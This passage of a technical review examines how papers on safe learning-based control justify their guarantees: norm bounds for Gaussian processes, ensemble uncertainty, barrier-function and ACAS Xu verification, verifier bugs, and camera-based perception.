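The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues instead assumes that the true norm is one more random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The method generates 1,000 functions, discards some with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. With the paper's settings, B is large enough with probability 90%, a statement that holds with 99% confidence. Combining the 90% with δ = 0.01 gives a guarantee of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, for a whole run, which is low for a machine that must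 not crash.

In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the method underestimated the norm only twice. However, the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, so they resembled the functions that the method generates, and a real machine's score might not. The user also has to choose the range from which the method draws the bumps' random weights, and a wider range generally gives larger norms, so part of the guess has moved from B to this range. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that its main assumption implies a "sampling oracle", meaning access to the process that generated the true function.

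Wenzel and colleagues use finer and finer grids instead of random functions. They calculate the smallest norm consistent with the function's measured values on each grid, then extrapolate to the limit of these norms. They prove how fast the norms converge for functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Extrapolating from a finite number of grids is still, in their words, "to some extent heuristic".

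The paper says that its second algorithm always gave an upper bound on the true norm where this could be checked. But in its own table, the supposed upper bound for sin(2πx) with the first kernel is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it confirms that the output is an estimate.

The larger limitation is that the method needs noise-free measurements over the whole region, up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. SafeOpt can't collect such data, since many of the points would be unsafe. The method suits tasks where an engineer replaces a slow controller with a fast approximation and can query the slow one offline as often as needed. The abstract's claim to "remove a major obstacle" to practical deployment is reasonable for those tasks, but not for learning on a machine that can crash.

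*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) avoids the need for a norm bound by assuming that f is itself a random sample from the Gaussian process. The probability in its guarantee is then an average over functions, so the bound can fail more often for a particular function, like the one that failed in 13% of runs when the average was below 1%. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bounds when an application needs robust guarantees. The Bayesian approach also needs the right kernel, although *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) relaxes this by covering a range of plausible kernel settings.

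### Noise limits and calibration

The noise bound R is easier to interpret than the norm, but it can also be wrong. A position sensor that is usually accurate to a centimetre but occasionally jumps by a metre violates the theorem's noise assumption with R = 0.01. LoSBO requires a strict limit E on the noise, which rules out normally distributed noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) drops the usual assumption about the noise's tails and instead requires a way to sample the noise, but it still assumes a known RKHS norm.

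Some researchers adjust σ using data held out from training. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a formula for β that includes B, then enlarges σ until μ ± 1.96σ contains at least 95% of the held-out measurements, and states that this "preserves the guarantee". That is correct if B was valid, because the adjustment never narrows the interval. But the adjustment can't make up for an invalid B, because covering 95% of the held-out points doesn't bound the error at the other 5% or in regions with no data, which an exploring robot will enter.

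### When several networks agree

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so researchers often use neural networks to model a robot's motion. A network has no built-in σ, so researchers commonly train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as σ. A safety proof can then assume that the true motion lies within β times this spread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that papers on safe exploration typically assume an initially calibrated model, meaning one whose error bounds are already valid.

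The spread measures how much the predictions depend on the random start of training, not how wrong they are. Networks with the same design and data can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose five networks learn a car's braking from dry roads and then predict its deceleration on a wet one. Their predictions average 7.9 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the true value is 4. The error is 39 times the spread, so β = 2 or 3 would be far too small. If the predictions were identical, no finite β would be large enough.

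The uncertainty estimate of a Gaussian process with a standard kernel grows far from its data, as in the example with one measurement. The disagreement among an ensemble's members may also grow there, but their training doesn't ensure it. Ensemble disagreement is still useful for deciding where a robot should collect more data, since a wrong value in that use only wastes a trial. To use it as an error bound, a paper has to show that the true error stays below βσ in every situation the guarantee covers, including unfamiliar ones.

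### The case for a guessed β

Guessing a constant can be a sensible engineering choice. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt with a fixed β has worked well on real robots. If a crash requires only a restart, a few failures may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning, and Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods designed for that situation. A paper can then report the β it used and the number of unsafe trials, without mentioning a guarantee.

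If the paper does cite the theorem, readers can quickly check its β against the formula, which never gives a value smaller than B. Anyone who relies on the formula with β = 2 is therefore assuming that the unknown function has a norm below 2.

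## Verification that leaves out the deployed policy

A paper can have a valid barrier, the right input bounds and a justified limit on model error, and still not have verified the controller that runs on the robot. "Verified" can refer to any of three claims. For the cart and the wall, they are:

- A safe input exists. The function h = p − v²/2 satisfies the CBF condition, so the brakes are always strong enough to keep the cart in the safe set. A network that always accelerates towards the wall still crashes.
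- The network has a certain property. For example, a verifier might prove that the network brakes fully whenever the cart is within a metre of the wall. This is an open-loop property, a statement about one evaluation of the network. A cart that reaches that point at 2 metres per second still crashes, because it needs two metres to stop.
- The closed loop is safe. From every start with h > 0, the cart driven by this network never reaches the wall.

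Only the last claim describes what happens when the network controls the cart. It is usually the hardest to prove, because the verifier has to analyze the network and the cart's motion together over many steps.

### A valid barrier and a controller that ignores it

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a safe input exists. Each barrier function h is a network of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), so h consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. At a kink, h has no gradient, so the standard theorem doesn't apply.

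Kinks make up a negligible share of all states, but a verifier can't skip them. Zhang and colleagues give the example h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, with

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

and no limit on u. The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond. On each of its four sides, a large enough input of the right sign keeps h from falling, so a check of the sides alone would pass. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the side on the right needs u ≤ −5 and the side on the left needs u ≥ 5. No input does both. Once x₂ is above 0.2, it keeps growing until the state leaves the diamond, whatever the controller does.

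Zhang and colleagues find such corners by dividing the state space into boxes and keeping those that might contain a point with h = 0. They list the flat pieces and kinks in these boxes, and for each one they solve an optimisation problem to look for a state where no allowed input works. For nonlinear dynamics, the result is exact only if the solver finds the global optimum. The check took under two minutes for a barrier with 1,024 neurons and two state variables, but 3.9 hours for a spacecraft with six state variables and a barrier with three layers of 32 neurons.

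One test problem is a drone that flies at constant speed and has to steer around a tree trunk. A barrier with 32 neurons passed the check, but it failed when an SMT solver tested it together with the drone's nominal controller, which steers when no safety filter intervenes. The solver found a state where the barrier's value, h, is 0.0033. At that state, h rises at a rate of 0.0095 with zero input but falls at a rate of 1.30 with the nominal controller's input, fast enough to reach zero almost immediately. Both results are correct, because a safe input exists at this state but the controller applies a different one.

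Zhang and colleagues call the failed check a false negative. That is fair if the question is whether the barrier is valid, and they propose to run the controller behind a filter that enforces the barrier. If the drone flew with the nominal controller alone, the failure would be a real warning but not proof of a crash, since the drone could leave the set without hitting the tree.

### Collisions in a standard benchmark

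ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when and how to turn. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a large lookup table. Researchers later compressed an early version of the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Once a second, the system picks one of these networks according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The network takes the distance between the aircraft, their relative directions and their speeds as input, and either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right or reports no conflict.

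These networks became a standard benchmark for verifiers, with ten open-loop properties that make 186 checks across the 45 networks. One property is that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Early tools took from seconds to days per check and never finished some. At the field's annual competition in 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). These results don't show whether the aircraft stay apart, because a turn can be in the wrong direction or come too late, and the system can reverse it a second later.

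Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to settle that question under ideal conditions. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. Every encounter started with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is inactive.

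They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They rounded the state before passing it to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs.
2. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups.
3. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advice that led there. They ran the network on every rounded state in that region and kept the states where it would actually give that advice.
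4. They repeated this second by second. If no states remained, the rounded system could never reach that group of collisions. If a path led back to a valid start, they had found a collision.
5. They replayed each such path with the original networks, without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they tried again with finer rounding.

They found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one, the intruder was catching up from behind and the system's own aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system turned the aircraft back into it. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

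In another case, the system immediately advised a turn when a fast intruder came into range, but its slow aircraft still couldn't get clear. Even a slow aircraft can avoid such a collision. Suppose an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second meets an intruder head-on at 1,200 feet per second. It has about 50 seconds after the intruder comes into range, and a continuous strong turn would carry it about 3,500 feet to the side. Safe advice exists in that encounter, just as a safe input exists for the drone near the tree, but the networks may not give it.

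Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe under narrower conditions. With finer rounding than before, all 3.7 million cases passed when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the check took about 32 minutes. The rounded system also passed when its own aircraft flew at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. It failed when its own aircraft flew at between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and further refinement revealed a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

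Bak and Tran point out that a proof for the rounded system doesn't carry over to the original. A designer could make the proof apply by installing the rounding step on the aircraft. The proofs also check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran chose this simplification, which doesn't affect the collisions they found, for ease of presentation, and they describe how to extend the analysis to continuous time.

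They also tested how well random simulation finds these failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged. They drew the starting states uniformly from the system's operating range.

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
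| Fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found by working backwards (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

At an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93% of batches would contain none. A developer who ran one batch with converging altitudes would probably have reported zero collisions in 1.5 million encounters. There were collisions in the same-altitude batches, but they were misleading because they all involved intruders faster than 927 feet per second, and the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390.1 feet per second.

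These results apply to an early neural-network prototype, as the paper's title makes clear. Developers of such systems usually measure whether the system reduces collisions on average over realistic encounters. This is a reasonable measure because no advice can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it. But a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause some that wouldn't have happened without it, as in the case where the system turned its aircraft back into the intruder's path. Papers that verify the 186 open-loop properties are accurate if they claim only those properties.

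### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the code on the robot uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation. A property that holds for real numbers can therefore fail in the code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use as an activation function. Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

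Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to break a verifier's claims about image classifiers. The verifier certifies that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the network's answer. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for tiny changes that would alter the answer. They tested 64 images on five standard implementations of the network, which ran on ordinary processors and graphics cards. In 82 of these 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified range that the network classified differently. Each implementation failed at least once on each of the two image collections. Because they deliberately used borderline images, these results don't give the failure rate for ordinary images.

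How much rounding error matters depends on what the controller outputs. If a network sets a braking force, an error of one part in a million acts like a tiny disturbance that a proved margin can absorb. ACAS Xu is more sensitive because it gives the advice with the lowest score. If the scores for left and right are almost tied, a rounding error can reverse the turn.

Jia and Rinard warn that adding a small safety margin by guesswork doesn't restore the guarantee. Restoring it requires bounding the rounding errors in both the verifier and the running code, and stating which implementation the bound covers. Another solution is to restrict the network to coarse values, so rounding errors are too small to change the result. Bak and Tran avoid the problem for the network itself by running it on every rounded input instead of reasoning about its equations. Their result depends on the aircraft's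 computer giving the same outputs.

Engineers could also verify the code directly with general software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools also couldn't reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

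### Errors in the verifier

A verifier based on a sound method can still contain bugs. Researchers usually look for them by comparing tools. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, at least one of them is wrong. But if only one tool can solve a problem, there is nothing to compare its answer with. In one set of image classifier problems at the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem where no tool had found a counterexample. These proofs later turned out to be unsound.

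In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for verification tools, using cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. They then attacked each network with strong search methods and kept only the 206 counterexamples that the attacks missed. Because each case has a known counterexample, any tool that reports a proof for one of them has a bug.

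Three established tools reported false proofs. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs in all nine cases when using one of their two search strategies. Both relied on a software library that mishandled a type of layer that averages neighbouring values, a bug its developers have since fixed. Tools that share a library can make the same error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs, and its developers suspect a problem in how it used an outside solver. No tool reported a false proof on the plain fully connected ReLU networks, which are the closest to typical controllers.

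The competition tightened its rules in 2026. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the problem's constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves to compute the output. If the output meets its conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

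Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result on the competition's 3,373 main problems. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, and the other five had between 1 and 14. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, for example, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had no incorrect results.

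A tool with few recorded errors can still report unsound proofs. SobolBox had two incorrect results, but it reports a property as proved when an extensive search finds no violation, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with verifying 115 of the ACAS Xu properties. In a set of 200 image-classification problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition couldn't tell whether ACT's additional proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would settle such cases.

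### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Verifiers designed for single networks can now prove some closed-loop properties. Researchers combine the policy, the equations of motion and the barrier into one network, which takes the current state and outputs whether that state is safe and whether the next one stays in the claimed set. If the verifier proves that both conditions hold for every state in the set, the set is forward invariant under that policy, and the guarantee has no time limit.

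The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, called cersyve, with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and refuting six. This is progress because the result covers a specific policy and every state in a bounded region. But the networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and a full quadrotor model has 12 state variables, twice as many as the largest of these problems.

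In a related benchmark, verification tools must determine whether a learned controller stabilises a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine. To keep the problems manageable, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to this network, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

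Without a suitable barrier, a tool can use forward reachability, which calculates the set of all states the closed loop could reach, one step at a time. The exact set quickly becomes too complicated, so tools usually enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger shape, and the excess can build up. If each step widened the enclosure by an extra 5%, it would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, or ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. The enclosure would then probably overlap an obstacle even if the robot never came near it. Dividing the starting states into smaller groups reduces the excess but requires many more calculations.

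The size of the starting set and the time horizon matter a great deal in closed-loop results. According to Bak and Tran, earlier forward analyses of the same ACAS Xu networks covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. Another team needed 227 processor-hours to prove a simplified version of the system safe at one fixed pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's backward method analyzed the larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. It also needs no fixed time horizon, because it continues until no earlier states remain. However, it requires an aircraft model that becomes linear once the advice is fixed, and few enough rounded inputs to run the networks on every one. A policy that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for this method.

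A paper that verifies a closed loop for five seconds from a small box of starting states overclaims if it calls the controller safe without stating both limits.

### When a filter lets authors leave out the policy

A runtime filter can make it unnecessary to verify the policy. With the filter in place, the robot receives only commands that satisfy the barrier condition, so a proof that covers all such commands holds for any policy used with the filter. Researchers can therefore retrain the policy without repeating the proof, whereas a closed-loop proof for an unfiltered policy applies only to the version they checked.

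In that case, the authors have to verify the filter as it runs:

- The filter's optimisation must have a solution at every state in the claimed set, with the real input bounds and the function α that the filter uses. Zhang and colleagues check only the boundary, where α(h) = 0. Inside the set, a filter with too small an α may demand more than the actuators can deliver.
- The solver must return an allowed command before the deadline, and its numerical tolerance must be small enough for the safety margin. If it can run out of time, the proof has to cover whatever the robot does next.
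- The filter's output must meet the theorem's continuity condition, and the proof must account for the time between updates. For a ReLU barrier, the filter also has to apply extra conditions at the kinks. Zhang and colleagues' version solves a separate problem for each adjoining piece and picks the command closest to the policy's, so its output could jump from one piece to another.
- The filter must have the last word. If another component smooths or delays the command afterwards, the robot receives a command that the filter never checked.

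The policy still matters for everything except safety. Zhang and colleagues write that the filter can retain the nominal controller's performance while ensuring safety, but they verify only the safety claim. Near the tree, the filter would have to override the controller, and if this happens often, the drone may take a poor route or never arrive.

A proof that a safe input exists doesn't cover a robot that runs without the safety filter. Some researchers use a filter only during training, in the hope that the policy will learn to avoid unsafe commands and no longer need it. The policy may well learn this, but the proof doesn't show that it has. The researchers then have to verify the closed loop with the trained policy, or report only how it performed in tests.

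## Verification that leaves out perception

A closed-loop proof usually assumes that the controller receives the true state, such as the exact distance to a wall. A real robot must estimate that distance from camera images or lidar, which measures range with laser pulses, and its controller acts on the estimate. If the proof ignores the estimation error, the robot can crash even though the proof is correct.

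Suppose the cart is moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. If its camera overstates the distance by 0.2 metres, the controller starts braking at an estimated distance of 0.5 metres, when the true distance is only 0.3. The cart hits the wall at √(1 − 2 × 0.3), or about 0.63 metres per second, even though the brakes and the equations of motion are perfect. A faster cart that brakes at the last moment hits the wall at the same speed, because it also starts braking 0.2 metres too late. The safety filter gives no warning, because h is calculated from the estimated distance and stays at zero until impact.

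### Pixels are not states

When a controller reads only a position and a speed, a verifier can check every state in a region. Images are much harder to cover. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and most combinations of them look like static. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that not every such array is a valid image of the real world. Even defining the set of images that a verifier should check is therefore hard.

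Many verification tools check robustness, meaning that a network's output hardly changes when each pixel changes by a small amount. Robustness is easier to check than safety, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A network that reports a distance of 10 metres for every image is perfectly robust, yet a slow cart that relies on it never brakes. Small pixel changes also leave out ordinary events. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) gives the example of a slight change in camera angle, which can alter every pixel. A limit on pixel changes that allowed for this would be too loose to prove anything useful.

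The danger of an estimation error also depends on where the robot is. Chakraborty and Bansal note that the same error matters much more for a fast drone near a wall than for one in an empty hallway. They studied this effect on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline, using images from a camera on the right wing, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline. Chakraborty and Bansal rendered the camera's view at about a million states, recorded the steering at each, and calculated which starting states lead off the runway. They then repeated the calculation with perfect estimates.

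The aircraft left the runway from more starting states when it used the network's estimates than when it used perfect ones, so a proof that assumed the true state would have certified starts that fail with the network. At one place, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It was also safe there at night, when the marking was too dark to see, but elsewhere darkness hid the centreline and caused new failures. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one failure caused by the marking.

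### A worst-case bound on the error

The most direct remedy is to assume a limit on the estimation error and prove safety for every error within it. If the cart's distance estimate is never off by more than 0.2 metres, the controller can subtract 0.2 metres from each estimate. The cart then stops just at the wall if the camera's estimate is 0.2 metres too long, and 0.4 metres short of it if the estimate is 0.2 metres too short. If fog makes the estimate 0.5 metres too long, the cart brakes 0.3 metres too late and hits the wall at 0.77 metres per second.

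Lin, Pinto and Bansal apply this idea to the taxiing aircraft in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025). They assume the worst allowed error at every moment and compute whether the aircraft can leave the runway within 20 seconds. They took the error limits from a set of test images. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, they could verify safety with limits covering up to 99.68% of the test errors. With limits covering 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, although some other settings of its two gains were safe.

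This result is much more informative than a proof that assumes perfect estimates, but it leaves out about one test image in 310. If the aircraft used 20 images a second and the errors were independent, about 72% of 20-second runs would include at least one estimate outside the limits. A single bad estimate would rarely push an aircraft off the runway, but errors in consecutive images are not independent, and a misleading marking can stay in view for several seconds.

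Lin and colleagues write that assuming a bounded error loses no generality, because the limits can always be large enough to contain every error the robot will meet. This is true in theory, but nobody knows those limits in advance, and if they are large, there may be no controller that passes verification. Lin and colleagues point out a similar problem with measurement-robust control barrier functions, which add a margin for estimation error to the CBF condition and may not exist if the error limit is too large.

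Their second example is a rover that drives in the dark at 1 metre per second. They assume its position error grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which reset the error to zero. From this they calculate how long the rover can safely keep its lights off. For one of the rover's controllers, they also ran 10,000 random simulations from each state on a grid, and these missed many of the unsafe states the worst-case calculation found. The lighting schedule is safe only if the real error grows no faster than they assume.

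### Perception contracts

A single error limit is crude, because a camera may be accurate to 5 centimetres near a wall and only to a metre from far away. A perception contract allows the limit to vary. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, split the resulting proof into two conditions on a set R of safe states:

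- Conformance: at every state x in R, and in every environment considered, the actual estimate belongs to M(x).
- Correctness: from every state x in R, the controller keeps the next state in R for every estimate in M(x).

If both hold, R is forward invariant. Correctness involves no images, so researchers can prove it with the usual methods. Conformance is an assumption about the real camera and network, and researchers usually check it only on recorded data. Miao and colleagues write that earlier contracts can "rigorously prove system-level safety", and in the same paragraph that the evidence for conformance is empirical. The rigorous part therefore covers any perception system that obeys the contract, but it doesn't show that a particular one does.

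Miao and colleagues' own method uses a contract in reverse while the car is driving. A neural network takes the current estimate and infers the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. They tested this on simulated cars that use a camera to stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and it lengthened the trips by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance. They promise only "semi-formal" guarantees, which fits this evidence.

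### Error bounds near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive an error bound from the training data and design the controller to stay where the bound holds. Their argument combines two inequalities:

error ≤ R₀ + S × (distance from the training data)

distance from the training data ≤ d₀ + Φ × error

R₀ is the largest error at the training states, and S limits how fast the error grows away from them. The planned path stays within d₀ of the training data, and Φ measures how far the controller lets an error push the system. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

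error ≤ (R₀ + S d₀)/(1 − SΦ), provided that SΦ < 1.

For example, if R₀ = 5 centimetres, S = 0.2, d₀ = 50 centimetres and Φ = 2, the error stays below 25 centimetres and the robot stays within a metre of its training data. With Φ = 5, there is no bound, because an error can push the robot to places where the next error is larger.

Dean and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a simplified vehicle that had to follow a fixed route using images from a dashboard camera. Controllers designed with their condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it, and then perception failed.

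The guarantee requires a known linear model of the vehicle and a valid S. Dean and colleagues estimate S from the steepest error slope among dense samples, plus a margin that depends on another smoothness constant. They acknowledge that such bounds usually contain constants that nobody can measure in practice. Their basic theory also assumes that the same state always produces the same image, so it doesn't cover a sudden rainstorm or a newly parked car.

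### When the controller changes what the camera sees

Researchers often measure perception errors on logged images, but the controller influences which images come next. Suppose that in every recorded run, a driver stopped the cart at least half a metre from the wall, and the camera's distance error never exceeded 5 centimetres. An engineer installs a controller that drives closer to the wall and allows a 5-centimetre margin for camera error. Within half a metre, the wall fills the picture and the camera overstates the distance by 20 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, the cart starts braking 15 centimetres too late and hits the wall at 0.55 metres per second, even though the logged errors were measured correctly.

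Errors can also reinforce each other. When the taxiing aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointing away from the centre, its camera captured little of the runway and the network made unusually large errors. These led to bad steering, which could take the aircraft off the runway. Logs of well-driven taxiing would contain few such images. Dean and colleagues warn that data collected with one controller has a different distribution from the data a new controller will encounter, and that any statistical guarantee has to account for this shift.

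### Replacing the camera with a model

Another approach is to model the camera itself, so that verification covers the whole loop from state to image to command. Estornell and colleagues do this geometrically, by dividing a scene into objects and specifying how each moves in the image as the state changes. In CartPole, for example, the cart slides sideways and the pole rotates. For a range of states, they calculate lower and upper bounds on every pixel, then use bound propagation and forward reachability to find the range of next states.

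Estornell and colleagues obtained useful bounds several time steps ahead for three simple simulated systems, with images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, though the bounds widened with each step. The method is sound for images that follow its geometric rules, which suits simulators that draw a few plain shapes. A real camera also records shadows, glare and objects that the rules don't include. The researchers acknowledge that using the method on real scenes would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

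In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a neural network trained to generate images, called a surrogate, in place of the camera on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, one network uses a 32 × 32 image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another chooses how hard to brake. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove for each that the car stops in time, within a horizon of 238 steps (11.9 seconds).

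They tested their own colour surrogate and a greyscale one built by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025). The table compares their results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one graphics processor.

| Surrogate | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
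| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions have little to do with perception. The car can brake at 7.93 m/s² at most, so it needs almost 57 metres to stop from its top speed. About 3,300 of the cells contain at least one starting state from which even immediate full braking is too late. The greyscale system therefore comes close to the best any controller could do with these brakes.

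The verifier covers every starting state and every image that the surrogate can generate, which is impressive for a system with a camera. But the complete result is for the greyscale surrogate, which is the less faithful one. It scored 0.449 on test images, on a scale where 1 means identical images, and Akinwande and colleagues write that surrogates of its type lose the structure of the scene. Their colour surrogate scored 0.823. It varies only the height of the sun, so the result doesn't cover rain or a dirty lens.

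They also had to simplify the perception network. The one they used with the colour surrogate misjudges distance by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for a larger network of the original design. In ten GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only ten with the larger one.

Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour surrogate on simulated drives in which the controller knew the true distance. The resulting distribution shift is probably mild here, because the view depends only on distance and light, but it would matter more for a car that can also steer into unusual positions. They state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". They also name the surrogate beside each result in the abstract. A careless reader could still take the claim to resolve "over 80%" of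 the colour problem to mean that over 80% of the cells are safe, but a cell also counts as resolved if it contains a collision, and they proved 47% of the cells safe.

### A guarantee that weakens in a new environment

All these methods can fail when conditions change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a guarantee that includes a measure of how well its assumptions fit a new environment. Their method has three steps:

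1. Divide the states into tiles and collect many estimates in each. Calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each possible estimate. Together, the intervals describe a family of models that should contain the real system with confidence 1 − α.
2. Use a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities for such models, to find the lowest probability of success in the whole family. Call it 1 − β.
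3. Collect estimates in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its behaviour also fits the family.

The combined claim is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If fog makes the estimates much worse, 1 − γ falls and the guarantee weakens. A conventional proof would give the same guarantee as before, even though its assumptions no longer held.

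Peper and colleagues first tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The agent knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. With 576 tiles and α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% to 84% over ten starting positions.

Peper and colleagues then compared 14 sets of runs. In four sets with unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded and the reported confidence 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. In the other ten, they shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero every time. The method separates these two groups perfectly, but they left out smaller shifts because they couldn't classify them conclusively. An engineer would most need help with those smaller shifts, since a shift that halves the success rate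 is easy to notice without the method.

In their abstract, Peper and colleagues say they can guarantee "tight yet rigorous bounds on overall system safety". The word "tight" is an overclaim for this system, because the model checker guaranteed a success rate of only 58%, while the agent succeeded in every run under unchanged conditions.

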